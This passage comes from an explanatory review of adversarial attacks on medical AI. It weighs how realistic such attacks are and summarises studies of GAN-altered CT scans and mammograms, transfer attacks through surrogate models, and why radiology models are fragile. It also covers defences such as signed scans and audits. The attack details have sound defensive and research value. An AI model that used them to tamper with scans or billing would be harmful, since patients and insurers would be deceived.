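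Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that other risks deserve attention first. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Several of them worked at companies including Meta and Norton. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to evade detection.

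The most detailed sceptical review is *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023). They examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, drawn mainly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They found that such cases often involved academics working without malice, or outsiders who reported a weakness to the company so that it could fix it. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) claims that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their production systems within three years, but a list of that kind counts researchers testing a product as attackers alongside thieves.

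Some of the eight cases in the review are still concerning. One is a government tax theft, which Raff and colleagues class as black-box evasion. In another, outsiders found they could get malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the software associated with harmless files. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in that case, because anyone can obtain antivirus software and take it apart.

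None of these works searched hospital incident reports or insurers' claims, so together they are weak evidence about medicine since 2019. A successful attack might also leave nothing to report. If a payer's software approves an altered request, the file looks like any other approval, and neither the doctor nor the patient has a reason to complain. People often protest when a model wrongly refuses them, so the errors that come to light are probably not the ones an attacker would cause.

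Conventional crime, by contrast, has a long record. Chang and colleagues cite a US Justice Department case against 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. They also describe malware that stopped Illinois hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Yet 43.8% of the healthcare AI security studies they surveyed concerned evasion attacks, and only 8.2% concerned attacks that disable a model.

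### Easier ways to cheat

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that attackers could compromise only by making an invisible change to its input, and found no compelling example. They took the scenarios other researchers had used to justify their work and asked what a practical criminal would do instead. In the best-known scenario, a self-driving car misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Anybody could knock the sign over instead, while altering it takes skill and may not fool a real car.

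Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medicine. An intruder with full knowledge of the model could alter a scan to change a cancer diagnosis, but changing the patient's record would be much easier. A dishonest provider can bill for services the patient never received, or submit a scan of someone who really has the disease.

How well this argument works depends on who the attacker is. Raff and colleagues describe an attacker who must first get into the hospital's systems undetected. Finlayson and colleagues were mainly worried about authorised users, who don't need to break in. Raff and colleagues accept much of this. In their table of risks, they call white-box evasion "impractical" but rate evasion with partial or no knowledge as "realistic".

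A payer that checks images against the patient's earlier ones would catch a scan substituted from another patient, but not a perturbed image. Zhou and colleagues add that radiologists have notes and previous scans to hand, so they would quickly notice a different person's anatomy. An edited report can also be detected, since anyone who reopens the scan can see that the report doesn't match it.

There are also legal and moral barriers. The FAQ suggests that many doctors would hesitate to send an insurer a fake image but would comfortably rotate or rescale a genuine one, or pick the most persuasive of the many images taken. This is a good reason to expect subtle manipulation, but not computed noise, which the *Science* article itself called plain fraud. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give more practical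 reasons to expect noise. They argue that it could be harder to detect than a changed diagnostic code, and that small perturbations always look realistic, whereas software that redraws part of an image can make visible mistakes.

Picking images is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on the model's ordinary errors. The mammogram model gave a false alarm on about one healthy image in eight, so a fraudster with a dozen healthy patients would probably already have a usable image. Gilmer and colleagues note that many published defences raise a model's error rate on unaltered inputs, which gives an attacker more inputs to use unchanged.

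Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in the paper itself. He argued that for security the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A fraudster with a working attack can choose the patient instead of depending on whichever patients the model happens to get wrong.

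### Scans altered to deceive both software and radiologists

A human reader is the obvious safeguard against a deceived model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested alterations meant to deceive the reader too. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With it they added lung nodules to CT scans of healthy people and removed them from scans of people with cancer. Unlike the pixel attacks of 2018, these alterations change whether the scan shows a tumour.

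Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. The researchers ran the same scans through the lung cancer software that won a $1 million competition in 2017. On the 20 unaltered scans, the radiologists and the software made one mistake in total about whether a patient had cancer.

| Altered scans | Radiologists deceived | Software deceived |
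|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed (30 scans) | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results; according to its text, the tampering deceived the software completely. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The paper's figures for this round conflict slightly, but the radiologists still mistook added cancers for real ones 60% to 70% of the time and missed removed cancers nearly 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were so few scans.

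Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder method, in which a program pasted a picture of a real tumour into a healthy scan. One of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten pasted tumours but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours did not fit the surrounding anatomy and had the wrong grain. An attacker trying to fool an alert radiologist may therefore need the sophisticated method. The researchers did not test the pasted scans on the software, but the results with natural patches in the 2018 experiment suggest that software is easier to fool.

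Sceptics can also point out that the recommended defences against scan tampering are ordinary computer security. In a penetration test, a trial break-in meant to expose weaknesses, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network. The hospital did not encrypt this internal traffic, and its software supplier, with more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said that none of its customers did. The researchers recommend encryption, together with a digital signature that the scanner adds to each scan. The standard file format for medical images already allows such signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them. Hardening a model against changes of 1/255 per pixel would have made no difference, because adding a tumour changes the pixels far more than that.

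### Whether radiologists notice altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on mammograms, again using a GAN to add or remove signs of cancer. The alterations changed their model's answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319.

They then asked five breast imaging specialists, whose experience ranged from less than a year to 14 years, to say whether each of 436 images was real or fake. Half were fake. The specialists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the most experienced did worst. Each specialist then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions and took a second test on new images. Two improved at spotting fakes and the least experienced got worse, while the average detection rate rose only from 46% to 49%. Two of the more experienced specialists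 also became more likely to doubt real images.

The task differed from clinical work in ways that made fakes harder to spot in some respects and easier in others. The specialists saw images at reduced resolution, but they did not have to make a diagnosis, and they were looking for fakes in a set where half the images were fake. Fakes would be very rare in a clinic, so most of the images flagged by even the best specialist in the study would be real. That specialist caught 71% of the fakes in the first test but misjudged 6% of the real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, a reader with the same record would raise about 600 false alarms for every 10,000 images and might still miss the fake.

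Human readers offer better protection against imperceptible noise. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the image still looks healthy when the model reports cancer. A pixel attack is therefore most likely to succeed where no clinician looks at the image. Automated payment decisions are one such setting, although payers' current systems mostly process text and codes.

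### How common attacks would have to be

Raff and colleagues turn the dispute into a calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model and *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *cₙ* the cost of an ordinary error and *cₐ* the cost of an error that an attacker causes. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others, which favours the robust model on both counts. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

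$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1 - p)\,z$$

The left side is the loss the robust model prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on all other inputs. If both kinds of error cause equal loss, the equation reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

If the robust model is 90% accurate and all errors are equally harmful, it is the better choice only when more than about 5% of inputs are attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, an error caused by an attacker would have to do about 556 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify using the robust model. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which a defended image classifier outperformed the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

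Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, but they accept that an attack can be orders of magnitude more damaging than an ordinary mistake. In medicine, ordinary mistakes could even do more harm than attacks, since a fraudulent approval may cost an insurer a few thousand dollars while an ordinary error may be a missed cancer.

The value of *p* also varies between uses. The FAQ suggests asking whether the person who supplies the data wants a different answer from the organisation that runs the model. When a hospital uses software to decide which of its own scans to read first, usually nobody wants a different answer, and *p* is close to zero. The person who sends data to an insurer's approval software clearly does want one. A low value in the past doesn't guarantee a low value in future, since attackers respond to opportunity and a method that works for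 one provider can spread to others through a billing vendor.

### Evidence that would change the ranking

A single well-documented case would do much to persuade sceptics if it showed that someone had used information about a clinical model to compute the change to an image. Investigators would need both the original file and the altered one, and few hospitals keep anything that proves what the scanner first recorded. The case would be more persuasive if simpler fraud had been harder in the same circumstances, for example because the payer already matched each image to the patient.

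Audits could supply evidence before a scandal occurs. Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly re-examine a random sample of a model's decisions, which would put an upper limit on *p*. If auditors compared 3,000 randomly chosen images with the scanner's signed originals and found no alterations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 images had been altered after capture. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 images. Without signed originals the audit would be much weaker, because auditors could only look for cases where an expert disagrees with the model, and a few attacks would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary mistakes of a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

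Insurers could also look for attacks in their claims data. Raff and colleagues note that an attack becomes much less effective when the defender retrains the model, so an insurer could run old approved claims through a retrained model. The new model would refuse some honest claims, but a provider whose claims were refused far more often than those of colleagues with similar patients may have tuned its claims to the old model. If several large insurers found no such pattern, that would favour the sceptics, particularly if it were absent among borderline and expensive claims, where the motive is greatest.

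Both sides of the comparison need figures. A hospital could measure the gap that Finlayson described as "nowhere close" by logging every harmful error its models made and recording whether the cause was an unfamiliar group of patients, a biased model, a misunderstood alert or tampering.

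## Whether medical models are easier to attack than others

Finlayson and colleagues suggested in a 2018 preprint that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to adversarial attacks, partly because of the money involved and partly for technical reasons. Ma and colleagues added two more technical reasons, which concern the images and the networks. Some of these factors would let an attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image. Others would help an attacker imitate a model they cannot see, escape detection or reuse one attack for years. The evidence also varies from one factor to another.

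| Proposed reason | How it would help an attacker | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous diagnoses | Reviewers cannot easily prove the model wrong | Plausible but untested |
| Standardised image capture | The change need not survive varying light and angles | Plausible, but probably a small advantage |
| Slow hospital software updates | A working attack stays useful for longer | Plausible, argued mainly from one example |
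| Reuse of a few pretrained networks | A stand-in model resembles the real one | Measured, with a strong effect on some image types |
| Textured images | A smaller change is enough | Disputed, based on a few illustrations |
| Networks too large for the task | A smaller change is enough | Partly measured, and disputed |

### Ambiguous diagnoses, standard views and old software

A fraudster who picks images that specialists disagree about is harder to catch, but the model is hardly easier to fool. A borderline image needs a smaller alteration to change its predicted class, but that is true of any classifier, and white-box attacks succeed on almost every medical image, however clear the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether using disputed images makes fraud harder to catch. A study could show specialists altered versions of images that other specialists had disagreed about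 and count how often they rejected the model's answer.

The argument about standardised capture is that radiographers position patients and set exposures in fixed ways, so an attack on an X-ray does not have to survive the changes of light and angle that a self-driving car's camera meets. This only matters if the attack is made before the image is captured, as with a sticker on the lens. Someone who edits the file afterwards does not have to allow for those changes, whether the image is medical or not.

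Even in front of a camera, varying conditions protect other systems less than the argument assumes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered everyday photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the distance or angle. A large fraction of the images still fooled the classifier, although the researchers had done nothing to help the changes survive printing. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, so the test provides little evidence about extreme viewing angles.

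Finlayson and colleagues give one example of slow software updates, the International Classification of Disease, which is the standard list of diagnosis codes. As recently as 2013, most hospitals used the ninth edition, published in 1978, although the tenth had appeared in 1990. The preprint cites estimates that the change would cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. However, diagnosis codes appear in every record and bill in a hospital, while a vendor can replace an image model without changing most of them. The example makes slow repair plausible but does not show how long a hospital takes to replace a faulty model.

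There is better evidence that hospital imaging systems are old and exposed. Bortsova and colleagues cite a finding that imaging systems had more security problems than any other connected medical device, mainly because of outdated infrastructure and how people used the systems. They also cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Poor security makes the files easier to reach, and exposed images could help an attacker train a surrogate model, but neither makes the target model more sensitive to small changes to an image.

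### Accuracy after a change of one brightness step

Ma and colleagues measured that sensitivity directly. They used the same three tasks and network design as the 2018 experiment. The network, ResNet-50, was pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Their test sets ranged from 533 skin images to 10,644 retinal photographs.

They ran four white-box attacks with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. Two were FGSM and PGD, the latter with 20 steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps, 40 in this case, starting from the original image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) works on the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. At a budget of 1/255, the models' accuracy fell as follows:

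| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0% | 0.2% |

On skin images, the last three figures amount to one or two photographs. Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach results similar to those of the 2018 experiment with about a fifth of the budget.

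The chest X-ray model's collapse under attack is less informative than the retinal model's, because a model that barely separates sick patients from healthy ones is a poor stand-in for a clinical product. Its AUROC on unaltered images was only 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Its accuracy was 94%, probably because most of the test images showed healthy patients, so a model could score well by rarely reporting disease.

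Ma and colleagues also trained chest models with three and four possible findings. At a budget of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% for the two-class model, 10.1% for the three-class model and 3.0% for the four-class model. They concluded that more classes make a model more vulnerable. This makes sense for an untargeted attack, since each extra class gives the attacker another acceptable wrong answer. But the models with more classes were also less accurate before any attack (84.3% for four classes), and not every attack followed the pattern. CW, for example, was least effective against the three-class model. An ordinary 8-bit image file also cannot store a change of 0.3 brightness steps, so these results show how sensitive the models are, not whether someone could submit such an attack in that format.

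### The comparison with everyday photographs

The main claim of Ma and colleagues is that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday ones. As evidence, they note that attacks on medical images generally succeeded with perturbations below 1/255, while targeted attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. The second figure comes from a different kind of attack. An attacker who must turn a photograph of a dog into an aeroplane has a harder task than one who will accept any of 999 wrong answers. With two diagnoses there is only one wrong answer, so the attacker never has to reach a distant class. If having more classes helps an untargeted attacker, a model with 1,000 categories should for that reason be easier to attack than a medical model with two.

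Ma and colleagues cite a graph by Kurakin and colleagues for the 8/255 figure. Kurakin and colleagues tested the network Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with budgets from two brightness steps up. Even at the smallest budget, an untargeted one-step attack halved the model's accuracy, and the targeted attack made it misclassify most images at a fairly small budget. Their iterative attacks ran for few iterations, two or three at the smallest budget, compared with the 20 to 40 that Ma and colleagues used, so a longer attack might have succeeded with a smaller budget.

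Comparing untargeted one-step attacks is fairer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that FGSM, with budgets of 2/255 to 32/255, reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs to between 31% and 37%. The retinal and chest models of Ma and colleagues fell below 2% accuracy at a budget of only 1/255, while their skin model, at 30%, was about as accurate as the ImageNet one. Some of the gap therefore remains, at least for two of the three image types, but the networks and the number of classes still differ.

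Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, removed most of these differences. They took seven sets of radiology images, including brain MRI, head CT and chest X-rays, and four standard sets of ordinary images. They picked two classes at random from each ordinary set, so that every model chose between two answers. They then trained the same six network designs on every set, using the same training set sizes (500 to 1,750 images), and attacked all the models with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The attacks usually raised the loss more for the radiology models.

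Their explanation is that radiology images with different labels look more alike. A small tumour changes the label of a breast MRI from healthy to cancer, while a picture of a cat differs from a picture of a lorry almost everywhere. They call this property label sharpness and estimate it as

$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\|x_j - x_k\|}$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its label (0 or 1), and the maximum runs over all pairs among 1,000 sampled images. The numerator is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so the estimate is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was about two and a half times as high for radiology images as for ordinary ones.

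A model that classifies such images correctly has to change its answer over a short distance, which requires a steep slope. If its output can change by at most *K* per unit of distance, and it favours the correct answer by a margin *M*, then an attacker has to move the image by at least

$$R \ge \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

A higher *K* therefore lowers the minimum distance, but the real distance may be much larger. The argument that the model's slope matches the label sharpness also covers only genuine images, not adversarial ones, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

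In those experiments, the damage from FGSM tended to rise with label sharpness, but the correlation varied. Depending on the network, it was between 0.47 and 0.77 at a budget of 1/255 and between 0.18 and 0.58 at 8/255. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other differences between the data sets may matter. Their result supports the claim that radiology models are usually more fragile, but they tested only a one-step attack and small training sets, so it does not show how large the gap would be under PGD or for a commercial product.

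Skin photographs do not fit the pattern of radiology, and general statements about "medical images" hide this large difference. Konz and Mazurowski found that skin photographs had lower label sharpness than every radiology set, and that models trained on them were about as robust as models for ordinary images, or fell between those and radiology models. This agrees with the result from Ma and colleagues, whose skin model kept 30% accuracy under FGSM. Clinics also take skin photographs in a standard way, so standardised capture alone does not explain why radiology images are easier to attack.

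### Textured images and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause of this fragility using saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most. The marked areas were much larger on some medical images than on everyday photographs. They suggested that biological textures, such as the fine detail in a retina, lead the network to focus on areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They conceded that this is only part of the explanation, because everyday photographs can also have complex textures. A few maps chosen as illustrations are weak evidence, and nobody varied the texture to see whether the attacks became easier.

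Ma and colleagues considered the size of the network more important. They found that ResNet-50, which was built to separate 1,000 kinds of object, had rather simple internal patterns for medical images, and this suggested to them that the task did not need such a large network. They then plotted the loss around individual images, moving away from each in two directions, one computed from the model itself and one from surrogates. The loss rose very steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around everyday photographs.

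A steep rise shows that the model is fragile, but it does not show why. To test the explanation, someone has to keep the medical task the same and change the network. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, did this with five networks, from a plain network of five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns) to ResNet-50. They trained each one ten times, without pretraining, on chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. All five were about equally accurate on unaltered images, at 95% to 97%. PGD then left them with these accuracies:

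| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | OCT, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The budgets appear to be in brightness steps of 1/255. The five-layer network did best everywhere, and on chest X-rays robustness fell fairly steadily as networks got larger. But on skin and OCT images, there was no clear difference between ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and results varied widely between training runs. If oversized networks were the main cause, ResNet-50 should have done worse than ResNet-20 on these images, because it has more than twice as many layers.

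The large gap is between the five-layer network and all the others, and they differ in more than size. The ResNets have skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, and Bortsova and colleagues cite research that found these connections make a network more vulnerable. Rodriguez and colleagues call the five-layer network the least complex, but it has about 8.5 million weights because it uses wide filters, 7 by 7 pixels, and doubles their number at each layer from 32 to 512. Ranking the networks by number of weights might give a different order.

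For each type of image, they also chose the budget with the widest gap between the best and worst networks. The table therefore shows the largest differences they found, and a hospital should not expect the same benefit at other budgets. The paper also prints the same four average accuracies on unaltered images for the ResNets on skin and on OCT, which suggests a copying error in one of the two.

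Other studies add to the doubt. Rodriguez and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network's design hardly affected its resistance to a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can fool the network on many images. That work covered only large networks. Bortsova and colleagues cite a comparison of 18 networks on everyday photographs in which deeper versions of a design were slightly more robust. After adversarial training, the order on OCT images reversed, and ResNet-50 was the most robust of the ResNets.

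Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals without security expertise choose the smallest model that performs well enough. This is reasonable because a smaller model of equal accuracy adds no wrong diagnoses, but it does not replace testing the particular model. Attacks of a tenth of a brightness step cut the accuracy of their four ResNets on skin images from about 95% to between 38% and 53%, whereas Konz and Mazurowski had found skin models comparatively robust. The training method and the exact task probably matter as much as the field of medicine, given how much the two studies disagree about one type of image.

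### What an outsider can do with a surrogate model

The attacks described so far assume full knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge has to train a surrogate model and hope that adversarial examples made for it also fool the target. This could be easier in medicine, where models are often built from a few pretrained networks. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes used to detect the spread of breast cancer. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and trained each from either ImageNet-pretrained or random weights.

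The figures are AUROCs averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks, so anything below 0.5 is worse than chance. Both attacks had a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, about two and a half brightness steps. The attacker could not query the target. In the first experiment, the target and surrogate were trained on the same images, which favours the attacker.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
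|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target trained from scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, an attacker whose own model shared the target's design and pretraining did as much damage as one with access to the target itself. Even with a different design, the attack left the target ranking patients worse than chance. Pretraining helped the attacker less on chest X-rays and hindered him on lymph node images. The attacker gained more where pretraining improved the model's performance more. Pretraining raised AUROC on unaltered images by 0.08 for retinal photographs, by 0.03 for chest X-rays and not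 at all for lymph nodes.

Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained models end up with similar boundaries between healthy and diseased, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary also pushes it across another's. Pretrained models of the same design start from identical weights, but this cannot fully explain the effect, which also appeared between different designs. The models probably keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs. When the attacker trained a surrogate from scratch and the retinal target was pretrained, the attack mostly failed and the target kept an AUROC of 0.80. This gives developers little protection, because pretraining is so common that an attacker would guess the target used it.

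Different training data also made the attack harder. Bortsova and colleagues split each collection by patient into two halves, then trained the target from scratch on one half and the surrogate on the other. When the two models had the same design, this raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images and from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph node images. Halving the surrogate's data again raised the retinal figure to 0.75. Earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical images had trained the target and surrogate on identical data, so they probably overstated what an outsider without the developer's data could do.

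Keeping training data private did not protect every model. In another test, the target was trained on a tenth of one half of the data and the surrogate on all of the other half. The pretrained retinal model's score still fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design, and to 0.45 when it had a different one. With a surrogate of the same design, the chest model fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 and the lymph node model from 0.79 to 0.73. Retinal models therefore seem unusually vulnerable to outside attackers. However, the target and surrogate used images from the same public collection, and an attacker with images from another hospital's cameras might do worse.

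Bortsova and colleagues used their black-box results to dispute the claim that medical models are easy to attack. They found that changes to the images became visible before they did the most damage, and that even changes of 0.02 were faintly visible on X-rays. But their argument depends on an experiment with models trained from scratch. When they attacked pretrained retinal models with changes of the same size, which they described as almost imperceptible on retinal photographs, the models' scores fell to 0.00. They also judged visibility mostly by eye themselves, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

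### High success rates with untrained models

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates of transfer in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They ran seven attacks on four sets of medical images, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They compared four convolutional networks with three vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Attacks made on one transformer fooled another 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, and attacks between convolutional networks succeeded 72.0% to 82.4% of the time.

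These rates are unreliable evidence about clinical models. Curl and colleagues used the networks with their ImageNet weights and did not train them on the medical tasks. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model misclassified the altered image, even if it had also misclassified the original. A model that guessed at random among the seven diagnoses in their skin data would be wrong 86% of the time without any attack. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured how many attacks survived printing, by counting only images the model had classified correctly before the attack.

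In Curl and colleagues' tests, the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% when the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold. They conclude that success depends little on the size of the change, but a simpler explanation is that many of the models' answers were wrong before the attack. Bortsova and colleagues, whose models had learned their tasks, found that larger changes did more damage in most cases.

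Curl and colleagues argue that studies should report how much an attack changes the image as well as how often it works, and that advice holds whatever their own data show. They used three measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark in the two images, the L₂ distance adds up the squared changes and takes the root, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is

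$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the average squared change. For images of one size, PSNR and the L₂ distance carry the same information, since both depend only on that average, so the perfect inverse ranking that Curl and colleagues report between them is a matter of arithmetic. SSIM adds something, but Bortsova and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on a value below which people start to see the change. A useful report for a hospital would give the success rate on images the model first got right, at a budget that radiologists had failed to notice in a blinded test.

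### What publishing a model's design gives away

The transfer results create a dilemma for developers over how much to publish. Finlayson and colleagues expected the designs of most medical image models to become public, because doctors and regulators rely on peer review. But an attacker can use the same details to build a good surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems withhold the network design, the starting weights, the names of any public data they used, and details of the patients, scanners and protocols behind the training data. Developers would still publish the methods and data used to evaluate the model, so that others can judge whether it is safe and works well.

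Some of these details are more useful to an honest buyer than to an attacker. A hospital needs to know which patients and scanners a model's training data came from, because the model can fail on patients unlike those in the data even without an attack. Published test results help only if the test patients resemble the hospital's own.

Hiding a model's design protects some models more than others. When the attacker guessed the design wrong, a pretrained retinal model's AUROC under attack rose from 0.00 to 0.24, which is still useless. Under the same conditions, the lymph node model had an AUROC of 0.75, much closer to its normal 0.87. Secrecy protects less against attackers who can query the model, but Bortsova and colleagues did not test such attackers.

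They also suggest that developers consider unusual network designs and skip pretraining, provided performance does not suffer much. Performance did suffer on retinal photographs, where training from scratch lowered the clean AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86 with the larger training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the small one. That loss would affect patients even if no one attacked the model. For lymph nodes, developers could drop pretraining without losing accuracy, but in the main experiment doing so made attacks from a similar surrogate more damaging.

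Researchers face the same choice. Bortsova and colleagues published their code and all their trained models, which lets others check the results but also gives attackers ready-made surrogates for three medical tasks. Those models were experimental, so publishing them probably helped science more than it helped fraudsters. The balance would be different for a model that decides payments.

An independent evaluator could reduce the conflict. Bortsova and colleagues describe a private setting in which the developer or another organisation tests a closed system and does not disclose the attacks it used. The evaluator could receive the full design in confidence, run white-box attacks and publish the model's accuracy under them. The hospital would still receive the details it needs about the training population. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, so they would have to trust the evaluator's competence.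 That trust would matter most where the developer pays for the evaluation.

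## What counts as a small change in records, heart tracings and mixed data

A single budget ε suits photographs because pixels share one scale, no single pixel matters much, and one brightness step means about the same in a corner as in the centre. A patient's record has none of these properties. It holds measurements in different units, codes that are either present or absent, dates, and blanks where nobody ordered a test. Its entries also constrain one another. For example, a date of birth fixes the patient's age at every visit.

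### One record under a uniform budget

Developers often divide each field by its standard deviation, the typical distance of a value from the average, so that a model can handle years and millimoles together. The obvious way to carry over the pixel budget is then to let every field change by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The following record and standard deviations are invented. The standard deviations are 16 years for age, 0.6 mmol/L for potassium and 1.2 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. One patient in five has the diagnosis code.

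| Field | Value | Largest change allowed | What the change would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 years | 1.6 years | The age contradicts the date of birth |
| Potassium | 4.9 mmol/L | 0.06 mmol/L | Less than the step of 0.1 in which laboratories usually report |
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL | 0.12 mg/dL | An ordinary difference between two blood samples |
| Type 2 diabetes code | Present (1) | 0.04 | The patient has 96% of a diagnosis |
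| Lactate | Not measured | Undefined | There is no result to change |

The same budget allows a trivial change in potassium, an impossible one in age and a meaningless one in the diabetes code. A yes-or-no field that is "yes" for a share *p* of patients has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.4 here, so removing the code is a change of 2.5 standard deviations. A uniform budget that allowed this would also allow the patient's age to change by 40 years. Removing a code that only 1% of patients have would need a budget of about 10 standard deviations, even though a clerk can delete either code with the same few keystrokes.

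A missing test, such as lactate, causes a different problem because many models fill the blank with an average before computing anything. An attack on the model's final input can change that average, but a person submitting the record cannot, because the software fills the blank afterwards. That person can only order the test or invent a result. Either would add information beyond the lactate value itself, since doctors tend to measure lactate when they suspect a serious infection.

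Records also differ from images in whether a human reader can still see the right answer after the change. A dermatologist who opens a perturbed photograph of a harmless mole still sees a harmless mole. But if someone changes the potassium in a record from 4.9 to 6.4, a doctor who reads it will be alarmed, and rightly so, because a true value of 6.4 can be dangerous. Like the doctor's reading, the model's output fits the record but is wrong about the patient. Robustness is only desirable for changes that should leave the answer the same, and making the model ignore this one would make it worse, so the remedy has to be a check on where the number came from.

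### A better set of allowed changes

A more useful definition replaces the single ε with a set of records that the attacker could plausibly submit in place of the original *x*:

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \Big\{x' :\; x'_j = x_j \text{ for } j \in F,\;\; x'_j \in S_j(x_j),\;\; \sum_j c_j(x_j, x'_j) \le B,\;\; r_k(x') \text{ holds for every } k\Big\}$$

*F* is the list of fixed fields, such as date of birth. *Sⱼ* is the set of values that field *j* may take, so a laboratory result can only move in reportable steps and a code can only become another valid code. *cⱼ* measures how hard or risky each change to field *j* is for the attacker, and *B* is the upper limit on the total across all changes. The rules *rₖ* specify how fields must agree with one another.

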